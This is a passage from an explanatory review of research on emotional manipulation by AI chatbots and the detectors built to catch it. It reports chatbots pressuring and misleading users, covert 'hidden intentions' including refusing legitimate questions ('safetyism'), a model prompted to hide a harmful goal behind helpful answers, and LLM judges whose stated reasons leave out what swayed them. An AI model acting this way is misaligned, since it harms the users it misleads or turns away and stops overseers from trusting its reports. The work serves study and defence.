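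The chatbots may still have persuaded people dishonestly, despite these results. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation, so a chatbot that recites ten false statistics may manipulate people without any emotional language. A checkable claim can also provoke emotion. "Three children drowned here last year" would frighten many parents. Counting claims therefore doesn't separate factual persuasion from emotional persuasion.

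A newer experiment on investment advice also provides evidence, though weaker, that AI's influence depends on the quality of its argument. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two fund providers, one of which was worse however the market performed. Compared with no advice, a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not weaken its influence.

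The chatbot was also more persuasive than human advisers who earned a commission. Greubel and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts, partly with LIWC-22, a program that measures features of language such as how analytical it sounds. The AI's advice did sound more analytical, but such features explained little of its advantage. A persuasiveness score explained much more, but it came from GPT-5 mini, the same model that produced the AI's arguments. A higher persuasiveness score also comes close to restating the result, without explaining what made the AI's arguments more persuasive.

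### Does tailoring a message help?

Personalisation could matter for emotional manipulation, since a chatbot could generate frightening messages for someone whose personal information shows they are anxious. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information, including giving the model the participant's own explanation of their views. Personalisation increased opinion change by 0.43 points on average, and none of the methods added more than 1 point in any of their studies.

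Tailoring did better in a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues. Messages that AI had adapted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The messages were short adverts about consumer products, health and politics.

Both findings may be right. An advert has one chance to appeal to the reader, so choosing the right approach in advance could help a great deal. A chatbot can adapt its replies to what the user says, even without a profile, so a profile may add little. The studies also used different kinds of information. Knowing someone's age and political party may help a persuader less than knowing that they worry constantly about money.

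### An experiment that would isolate emotion

De Freitas and colleagues came closer to testing emotional tactics directly in their goodbye experiments, because they randomly assigned the messages. But they measured how long participants kept chatting, not what participants believed, and the messages differed in content as well as emotion.

A better test would change the emotion and keep the facts the same. Suppose a chatbot sells flood insurance to people who live in an area with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Researchers could randomly assign each person to one of four conversations:

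- a neutral one, which gives the risk and the average cost of repairs
- an emotional one, which gives the same figures and asks the person to imagine their children's photographs floating in the kitchen
- a manipulative one, which adds that a flood is almost certain within a few years
- one about an unrelated subject, to show how much people's answers change anyway

Randomly assigning who hears the frightening version would prevent a user's resistance from determining which tactic the chatbot uses, as it did in the guilt example. The researchers would also have to give the chatbot a fixed list of claims in advance. If they let it improvise and later discarded conversations with different claims, they could bring back the same problem, because a user's objections affect which claims come up.

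Sentiment analysis would help check that the emotional version sounded more emotional, but participants would also have to say how frightened they felt. The main outcome should be a choice that costs money, with a follow-up a month later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained after a month.

The experiment would need many people because the differences may be small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

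people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

In Shen and colleagues' data, belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would therefore take about 1,900 people per group, or 7,600 for all four.

If the emotional conversation changed more minds than the neutral one, the researchers could attribute the difference to the emotional wording, and if the manipulative conversation changed even more, they could attribute the further increase to the false alarm.

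## Can a detector explain why it flagged a message?

The flood insurance experiment would help explain why a message changes people's minds, but a detector's explanation usually covers why the software gave the message a certain score. Suppose a detector flags "Please don't leave, I need you!" because of the word "need", but the user stays only to see what the chatbot will do next. The word explains the flag but has little to do with why the user stayed.

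Highlighted words, lists of tactics and a judge's written reasons explain the detector's output, as does finding the scene behind a peak in a sentiment arc, but they don't explain how a message influenced someone. That requires evidence about people, such as De Freitas and colleagues collected when they asked participants how a chatbot's reply to their goodbye had made them feel. They asked about enjoyment partly because it is hard to call someone manipulated if they stay for pleasure.

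### Dividing a score among the words

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a detector, they divide a message's score among its words. A toy detector might give 0.1 to a message with only "please", 0.2 to one with only "need", 0.7 to one with both and 0 to one with neither. A word's share is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the words could be added.

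| Order | "Please" adds | "Need" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Please", then "need" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "Need", then "please" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The shares always add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no words, here 0.7. Ten words can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of these orderings.

The shares show which words raised the score, and this can expose a bad detector. If a swear word gets most of the score, the software may be treating rudeness as manipulation. But the shares don't show how much of the score comes from words appearing together. Separately, "please" and "need" would add only 0.3 in total, so the other 0.4 comes from the combination. The method splits that 0.4 equally between them, so someone who sees only the final shares can't tell that it came from the combination.

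Shapley values also can't attribute a score to anything the detector didn't receive, such as the timing of a message or the relationship between the speakers. "Please, I need you" may be pressure when a companion app writes it to a user who is saying goodbye, and a request for help when a patient writes it to a nurse. A detector that receives only the message gives both the same score and the same Shapley values. Including the earlier conversation would help only if the detector had learned that a goodbye changes the meaning of what follows.

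Experts may also reject the passages that software picks out. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examined a related method, which extracts passages to explain a classifier's verdicts on cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Legal experts disagreed with the passages it extracted. LLM judges were a poor substitute for the experts, reaching at best fair agreement with one of them on a sample of 30 documents.

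### A profile of tactics

*ExTax* explains its verdicts with a list of tactics instead of highlighted words. Its developers built it to detect disinformation in news articles and social media posts, so a flag means "probably disinformation", not "manipulative". It describes each text using 17 categories:

- six persuasion strategies: attacks on reputation, justification (such as appeals to authority), oversimplification, distraction, calls to act or think a certain way, and manipulative wording
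- five emotional appeals: fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness
- six narrative roles: protectors, people who sacrifice themselves or fight for change, open aggressors, hidden deceivers, corrupt or incompetent institutions, and victims

No existing dataset had all these labels, so the developers asked four large language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether each category was present. They then turned the votes into a training target:

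target = p(1 - αH) + 0.5αH

Here p is the share of models that answered yes, and α is a constant of about 0.19. H measures disagreement, from 0 when all the answers match to 1 when they are evenly split. If three of the four models detect an appeal to fear, p is 0.75, H is 0.81 and the target is 0.71. The formula moves disputed labels towards 0.5, so the detector learns less from them.

A small network built on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, learns to predict the 17 targets from the text. Another component combines these predictions with the text to reach a verdict. For one post about a vaccine that was "a year away", the profile listed justification, a call, manipulative wording, hope, sadness, hidden deceivers and victims. A fact-checker can look for each of these in the post and disagree with any of them, which wouldn't be possible with only a verdict.

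The profile is still only a partial explanation, because the final component also uses the text directly and can rely on patterns that the profile doesn't show. The profiles are also unreliable, with an average F1 of only 0.45 against the language models' labels. The developers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the profiles help fact-checkers or moderators.

ExTax was compared with seven other detectors on five datasets. The other detectors included RoBERTa-large, trained on the text alone, and DRES, which combines simple classifiers based on word frequencies. Three others use a large language model: RAEmoLLM shows the model a similar example, chosen partly for its emotion; FACTUAL tests how the model's answer changes when the text is altered; and PCoT has the model analyse persuasion before deciding. The scores are F1, averaged over the two classes, disinformation and reliable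 text.

| Detector | All texts | Posts | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExTax | 0.846 | 0.955 | 0.797 |
| RAEmoLLM | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.798 |
| PCoT | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.844 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.814 | 0.927 | 0.758 |
| FACTUAL | 0.756 | 0.643 | 0.803 |
| DRES | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0.619 |

ExTax beat the less transparent RoBERTa-large by about three points, so producing a profile doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. Its overall lead is less convincing because the developers built their own versions of several rivals, sometimes simplified, and ExTax's score ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 depending on one internal setting. The paper also calls ExTax the runner-up on articles, although its F1 there is the fourth highest.

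### Do a judge's reasons match its verdict?

An LLM judge can explain a flag in a sentence, such as "The chatbot uses guilt by saying that the user's departure will hurt it." Such a sentence is easier to read than a table of shares, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the decision.

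One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to change an irrelevant detail and, if the model's choice changes, check whether the explanation mentions that detail. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers or stories and give a reason. They added invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other, then swapped them. GPT-4o's preference between answers to factual questions shifted by 30 percentage points towards whichever had the newer date. Claude 3 Haiku's preference between stories shifted by 71 points. Neither model's reasons ever mentioned the dates.

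Two of the six models mentioned the dates in 46 and 57 percent of their reasons when judging factual answers, but the dates still affected their judgments. When judging stories, they mentioned the dates in at most 5 percent of their reasons.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found a similar problem with judges of summaries. When they showed the judges the same summaries with true labels, false labels or meaningless badges, both verdicts and explanations moved towards the labels. In their remedy, the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, before stating a preference, then has to base its scores on those notes without editing them. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to the labels.

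*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) applies the same order to propaganda. Its detector writes its reasoning first, then bases its verdict on that reasoning. This makes it harder to invent reasons after the verdict, but an irrelevant label could still influence which reasons the model writes.

Asking another model whether the reasons are correct doesn't solve the problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request. They rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but the ratings had little to do with whether the explanations were faithful. When asked a more specific question, at least one judge could tell almost perfectly whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved.

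An investigator can use the same idea to test a manipulation detector directly. If the detector's stated reason for flagging "Your account closes at midnight" is false urgency, the investigator can remove the deadline and run the detector again. If it still flags the message, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The studies of irrelevant labels didn't cover judges of manipulation, and Marioriyad and colleagues used fairly old models, so the size of the problem for current manipulation detectors is unknown.

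### Do explanations help people judge?

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped people notice the detector's mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. The shares of wrong answers they accepted can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

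| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was correct | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Only showing arguments both for and against an answer clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones. But with 25 people per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. A manipulation detector could copy the two-sided format by showing the best case that a message is harmless next to its reasons for flagging it.

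Other results are mixed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People were right 72.5 percent of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5 percent with its answers alone. Even so, when the model was wrong, they got the right answer less than half the time.

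The LSAT result may be better because readers can check an argument against the question. For manipulation, they can use the transcript to check whether a chatbot wrote "I exist solely for you", but not whether an account will close at midnight.

### Emotion and persuasion inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside the model that writes or reads a message. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers that a language model uses to represent text:

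score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the model's internal numbers, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If a probe can recognise anger, the model's numbers contain information about anger, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use a method called steering, in which they change the numbers in the direction associated with anger while the model is writing and see whether the output becomes angrier.

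In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended, and three raters who didn't know which texts were which all agreed that it had. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found similar emotional directions across different languages, and steering worked even in Hindi, where it was weakest.

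*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models, and all responded in the expected direction. The size of the internal change ranged from 17 to 7,591 at similar steering strengths, largely because the models arrange their internal values differently. A detector based on these measurements would need a separate threshold for each model.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes to find the point in a conversation where someone was persuaded. Persuasion happened in the last one or two turns of artificial conversations, but most often around the middle of human ones. The paper suggests using probes to study manipulation too, which would take less computation than questioning a language model about every message.

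A company could run such probes on its own chatbot and look for strong emotional representations behind neutral wording. None of these four studies tested whether this method detects manipulation, and a probe for sadness would presumably also react when a user asks for a sad poem. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial chatbot's internals. They could run its messages through an open model, but that would show how the open model represents the text, not why the chatbot wrote it. Steering helps explain what a model writes, but not how the text affects a reader.

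### Warnings for the people being influenced

In experiments, warnings can change how people respond to posts. In *What's in a Label?* (Jose, Geeng and colleagues, 2025), 1,187 participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share social media posts that used propaganda techniques when the posts were labelled. *Flagging Emotional Manipulation* (Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama, 2025) found that 945 Americans' reactions to true and false health posts depended on the type of label. Testing true posts matters because a warning that puts people off accurate health advice does harm. The benefit of warnings may also fade, judging by the title of *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), a study of a tool that explains propaganda and adds background information.

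Explaining a chatbot's purpose can reduce its influence even if the explanation names no tactic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no disclosure, and by 6.3 points when they saw its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Labeling it only as AI made no measurable difference. People who saw the instructions may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones.

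*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested live warnings from a real classifier. An animated dog barked when the classifier detected one of five dark patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand, then named the pattern and asked the user to reconsider. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at ten fixed points.

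| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the easily dismissed warning had a statistically significant effect compared with no warning. In that group, 13 percent chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 50 percent without a warning. Yet that group was not significantly better at recognising manipulation. Participants could press a button to flag any message as suspicious, but across all groups, 80 percent flagged none of the ten messages scripted to contain a dark pattern. The warning may have made people more careful without teaching them what to look for. Roughly a third of the alerts in that group were also false alarms, appearing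 when the script called for no dark pattern.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanations. The researchers adapted the harmful chatbot from Shen and colleagues' study and randomly assigned 488 people to use it with or without a warning system. After the third reply, the system warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could open any flagged reply to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden goal it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78 percent.

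This doesn't show that the explanations caused the effect. No group saw the notice alone, so learning that the chatbot might be manipulative could account for much of it. Everyone also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would make people distrust an honest one. The statement about how a tactic might be affecting the user explains the tactic's influence, but the software didn't measure what that person felt.

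The warnings also relied on information that a detector wouldn't usually have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and hidden goal it would use, and the system took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. An LLM classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a working tool that highlights sentences and names the persuasion technique in each, but its classifier's average F1 over 23 techniques is only 0.24, so it will often name a technique that isn't there.

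## Why do detectors fail in real use?

When manipulation is rare, most of the messages a detector flags can be harmless, even if it classifies most messages correctly. There are so many harmless messages that wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are manipulative messages. Detectors that rely on emotional tone also make mistakes unrelated to rarity, such as treating a sincere plea as pressure.

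### A test with ten hidden intentions

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested detectors on what they call hidden intentions, meaning covert agendas in a model's output that can steer a user's beliefs or actions. They list ten kinds:

- strategic vagueness, which avoids any claim that someone could check
- authority bias, such as invented credentials
- "safetyism", the refusal of legitimate questions
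- simulated consensus ("most people think...")
- unsafe coding practices
- commercial manipulation, such as undisclosed advertising
- political manipulation
- selective personalisation, which flatters users or mirrors their beliefs
- emotional manipulation through fear, guilt, urgency or false intimacy
- disinformation and bias

The researchers first showed that all ten categories of behaviour occur in publicly available models. They gave three models five prompts per category that were likely to bring out the behaviour, and every model showed each behaviour at least once. When a user who had ordered a family-size pizza asked what to do, Grok 3 mocked them for "drowning in grease and self-indulgence".

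They then built a test set of 4,000 prompts and replies, half of them manipulative. Two small open models displayed a hidden intention whenever a certain topic came up and otherwise answered normally. For emotional manipulation, the models made distressed users feel guilty about food in one part of the set and about work in the other. These conditions are easy for a detector because the manipulation is obvious and fits into a single reply.

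Classifiers trained on labelled examples did well on the topics they had seen. When the same intention appeared in a new topic, such as guilt about work instead of guilt about food, their F1 fell below 0.15 in several categories. They also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones.

LLM judges performed better on new topics. Eleven models judged the replies, once with a description of the intention to look for and once with only a general question about manipulation. The table gives the results for four of them.

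| Judge | Told what to look for? | Harmless replies flagged, all ten categories | Manipulative replies missed, all ten | Harmless replies flagged, emotional only | Manipulative replies missed, emotional only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 19% | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 11% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 10% | 27% | 13% | 10% |
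| o3 | Yes | 10% | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| o3 | No | 3% | 52% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 15% | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 66% | 2% | 91% | 1% |

Without a description, the judge model o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Giving the judge all ten definitions at once helped only partly, since GPT-4.1 missed 9 percent of the manipulative replies but still wrongly flagged 29 percent of the harmless ones.

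Srivastav and colleagues' figures for the GPT models don't support their view that emotional manipulation is diffuse and hard to identify. Without a description, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.89 for emotional manipulation, compared with 0.77 on average. The guilt in the small models' text was probably so open that it was easy to spot.

The researchers also conclude that more capable models don't solve the problem, because GPT-5.4's average F1 was lower than GPT-4.1's (0.84 against 0.89 with a description, and 0.75 against 0.77 without). Much of the decline was in detecting vagueness, hidden advertising and personalisation. GPT-5.4 was clearly better at detecting emotional manipulation when it had a description (F1 of 0.93 against 0.87), although its rates in that test seem to come from only about half as many replies.

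Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. Three people checked 40 replies in the emotional category, and the majority disagreed with the intended label on 4 of them. Three quite different judges also had the same 8.2 percent false positive rate in this category. That could happen if they all flagged the same 17 replies because those replies really were manipulative.

### Rare manipulation and false alarms

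Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 - prevalence))

A detector's precision is the share of the messages it flags that are actually manipulative. With a description, GPT-4.1's average false positive rate was 10 percent and its false negative rate 12 percent, so its recall was 88 percent. At these rates, if 1 percent of 100,000 messages were manipulative, it would catch 880 of the 1,000 manipulative messages and wrongly flag 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 880 / 10,780, or about 8 percent.

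| Prevalence | Precision with GPT-4.1's average rates | Precision with GPT-5.4's rates for emotional manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93% |
| 10% | 49% | 58% |
| 1% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

At a prevalence of 1 percent, catching all manipulation would raise GPT-4.1's precision only from 8 to 9 percent. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.9 percent for half of its flags to be right.

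The calculation assumes that the false positive rate is the same in real use as in the test. The rate could be much lower, since many people ask chatbots about code or recipes, and those conversations contain little that a detector could mistake for guilt. It could be higher on a companion app for lonely people.

Nobody knows how common manipulation by chatbots is. The nearest figure comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 percent of them, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. A reply can do this without any attempt to manipulate, so the figure is only a rough guide.

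The classifier gave this label to only 0.076 percent of all conversations, so false alarms can't have made up more than that share. This shows that false alarms can be far rarer than in Srivastav and colleagues' test. But even a false positive rate of 0.04 percent would mean that more than half of the labels were wrong.

A detector's precision can also vary greatly with the topic of conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. They found moderate or severe potential for this in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. If manipulation followed the same pattern, a detector with GPT-4.1's error rates would have a precision of 43 percent on conversations about relationships.

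A test on scams gives some reason for optimism about newer models. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of 240 scam conversations and wrongly intervened in 1 of 60 legitimate ones. The much older GPT-4o intervened in 133 of the scams and 12 of the legitimate conversations. If 1 percent of conversations were scams, Sonnet's precision at these rates would be 37 percent. But the test included only 60 legitimate conversations, so Sonnet's true false positive rate could be as high as 9 percent, which would reduce its precision to about 10 percent. Scams may also be easier to recognise than guilt trips, because a scammer eventually has to ask for something, such as money or a password.

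### What emotional tone hides

Software that relies on emotional wording can miss a message's purpose when the wording is calm. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, found that changing the tone of news articles lowered detectors' F1 scores by 4 to 21.5 points out of 100. The detector they studied most closely tended to classify neutral articles as real. Of the 22 fake articles it had detected in one collection, it classified 10 as real when they were rewritten in a neutral tone.

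Tone may not explain the whole drop, because an expert who checked some of the articles found changed facts in 3 of 10 negative versions and in none of the 10 neutral versions. Training a detector on neutral articles made it more robust, presumably because it could no longer rely on tone.

A chatbot can also manipulate someone without using emotional words. Asking "Are you sure you remember that correctly?" may be fair once, but asking it every evening could make a person distrust their own memory. Raising such doubt is one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for.

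Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag sincere distress as manipulation. Gao and colleagues describe a detector that flagged a harmless request to come and visit because it used emotional language. The same detector missed manipulation in a conversation where the speaker appealed to a shared identity and took the listener's agreement for granted. People also struggle with sincerity. Those who labelled the reality show conversations for Khanna and colleagues found that some lines fitted the definition of a tactic but sounded sincere.

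Distress is also common. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 user conversations, roughly four times as many as had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most of the conversations flagged by a detector that reacts to distress could therefore involve users who are upset but not being manipulated.

Pressure that builds over many messages is hard to see in any one of them. Suppose a companion app remarks on Monday that the user's friends seem busy, says on Wednesday that it always has time, and asks on Friday whether the user really wants to go to the party. Each message would seem friendly, but together they could isolate the user. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most groups of conversations with potential to distort the user's view of reality became more extreme as they went on.

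Other tactics depend on what the system knows about the person. "It's nearly the 14th. I'll be here that evening if you don't want to be alone" is kind from a neighbour. An app that has stored the date a user's husband died and sends her this message just before her subscription expires may be exploiting her grief. Shen and colleagues include such targeting in their account of manipulation, and they also consider how vulnerable the user is and whether the resulting action can be undone, none of which a sentiment score can reflect.

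### Dialects, languages and cultures

Detectors can also misjudge some groups of people more often than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar. The popular classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25 percent of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60 percent of those in AAVE. GPT-4o mini's false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high for the AAVE tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often.

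SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers counted any anger score of at least 0.05 out of 1 as anger. This low threshold can't explain why GPT-4o mini, which gave labels instead of scores, showed a similar gap.

Human labels also depend on who does the labelling. "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to a white reader but often means friendly teasing among African Americans. Dorn and colleagues therefore had only African American speakers of African American English decide the correct labels for tweets that used the dialect heavily. Labellers from outside the community saw more disgust in those tweets but less of the other emotions. The classifiers agreed more with the outsiders than with the speakers on joy, anger and disgust. Only three speakers of the dialect took part, so their labels can't represent a whole community.

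An auditor who used anger scores to find hostile chatbots would wrongly flag more replies in this dialect. If the labellers who checked those flags didn't speak the dialect, they might not notice the bias.

The evidence on other languages and cultures is more mixed. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), the Japanese texts had 326 labels for embarrassment, compared with an average of about 207 across languages. Cultural norms or the choice of texts may explain the difference. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared language models playing people from the US, Mexico and Chile with a study of real people. The models reproduced the broad pattern in how strongly people express different positive emotions, but not the size of the difference between the cultures. The experiment tested how models express emotion, so it is only indirect evidence of how they would judge it.

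By contrast, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used patterns inside language models to predict how people rate the emotion in English and Chinese words, including from one language to the other. This suggests that the models capture something common to both languages, though the ratings were for single words rather than whole messages.

### Screening for human review

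False alarms matter less if people use the detector only to choose which messages to review. In the example with 1 percent prevalence, reviewers would find 880 manipulative messages among the 10,780 flagged ones, compared with about 108 in the same number of randomly chosen messages. But reading the flagged messages would take 180 hours at a minute each, and reviewers would never see the 120 manipulative messages that the detector missed.

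A second detector with the same error rates could reduce the number of flagged messages to 1,764, of which 774 would be manipulative, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. They probably would be related, because two language models may well mistake the same sincere plea for manipulation.

Sharma and colleagues also used two stages, but to save computing. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, though it also discarded slightly more than 10 percent of the relevant ones. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of the human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient test, since rating a moderate case as severe would still count as a success.

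Reviewers can also become too suspicious. Khanna and colleagues' labellers warned that people who see too few harmless conversations tend to overestimate manipulation. Reviewers who read only flagged messages may do the same, because the detector picked those messages for looking suspicious. Mixing in randomly chosen unflagged messages would give reviewers a better sense of normal conversation and reveal some of what the detector misses.

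### Comparing whole systems

An auditor checking whether an app manipulates its users needs to know the share of messages that are manipulative more than a verdict on each message. If 1 percent of one app's messages and 11 percent of another's are manipulative, a detector with GPT-4.1's average error rates would flag 10.8 percent of messages from the first app and 18.6 percent from the second. A few thousand messages from each would clearly show the difference, although nearly half of the flags on the second app would be false alarms.

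If the detector's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them:

prevalence = (share flagged - false positive rate) / (recall - false positive rate)

For the second app, the formula gives (0.186 - 0.10) / (0.88 - 0.10), or 11 percent. This correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the first app's unusually emotional style raised the false positive rate to 15 percent, the formula, still using 10 percent, would give a prevalence of 7 percent instead of 1. De Freitas and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of goodbyes by having people read the replies.

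Many messages together can also reveal something that no single message shows. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a small language model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful and harmless for now. The model then gave ordinary advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious and tested whether software could distinguish the rest from answers the same model gave without the secret instruction.

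The test uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had further training as an assistant. For each answer, it calculates

evidence = log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) - log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

P is the probability that the base model gives the answer after reading a short description of each assistant. A positive result favours the harmful one. A single answer provides very little evidence, so Amram added up the results for 30 answers. Given a set of 30 answers from each assistant, the method ranked the two sets correctly 94 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 ranked them correctly only 48 percent of the time when Amram asked it which assistant had written the answers, about the same as guessing. A base model from a different developer reached 82 percent, so auditors might not need access to the company's own model.

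But the auditor has to guess the intention in advance. When the auditor described only an assistant with some hidden intention, the method also flagged a model that had simply been told to love owls. It was mostly detecting that the model had received an instruction, which companies routinely give their chatbots. Amram tested only small models that got their intentions from a prompt, not from training. The models' answers were harmless, so the method detected a secret intention but no manipulation.

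### Using the whole conversation

Conversation history could reveal pressure that builds slowly. Yue and colleagues told their judge to compare the user's position at the beginning and end of a conversation when rating how well the user had resisted manipulation. Hesitation or an emotional outburst counted against the user only if the user had also changed how they understood the issue, saw its risks or made decisions. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking distress for manipulation, but people also change their minds because of good arguments.

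Checking each message separately and flagging the conversation if any message looks suspicious would make false alarms more common. If the false positive rate were 1 percent per message and errors were independent, a harmless conversation with 20 chatbot messages would have an 18 percent chance of being flagged. It would be better to judge each conversation as a whole and measure the false positive rate on whole conversations.

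Even a complete transcript may leave out the information that a tactic depends on. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, so they couldn't follow the same person from one week to the next. A company could give its detector everything its app remembers about a user, including the date her husband died. The detector might then recognise the message about the 14th as manipulative, but the company would have to analyse some of her most private information.

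## What do autonomy and transparency require of AI that appeals to emotion?

A company that scans a widow's messages to stop its app from exploiting her grief also learns when she is easiest to exploit. Whether the protection is worth the intrusion depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong. Philosophers disagree about that, and therefore about whether telling people how they are being influenced removes the wrong.

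### Three accounts of manipulation

Two earlier messages make a useful test: the companion app's open plea, "Please don't leave, I need you!", and the dermatologist's true warning that delaying the removal of a mole could be fatal.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Manipulation can cost people money, but the paper describes the deeper harm as one to autonomy, roughly a person's ability to live by their own reasons. People can't examine an influence they don't notice. The dermatologist's warning isn't covert, so it isn't manipulative on this account.

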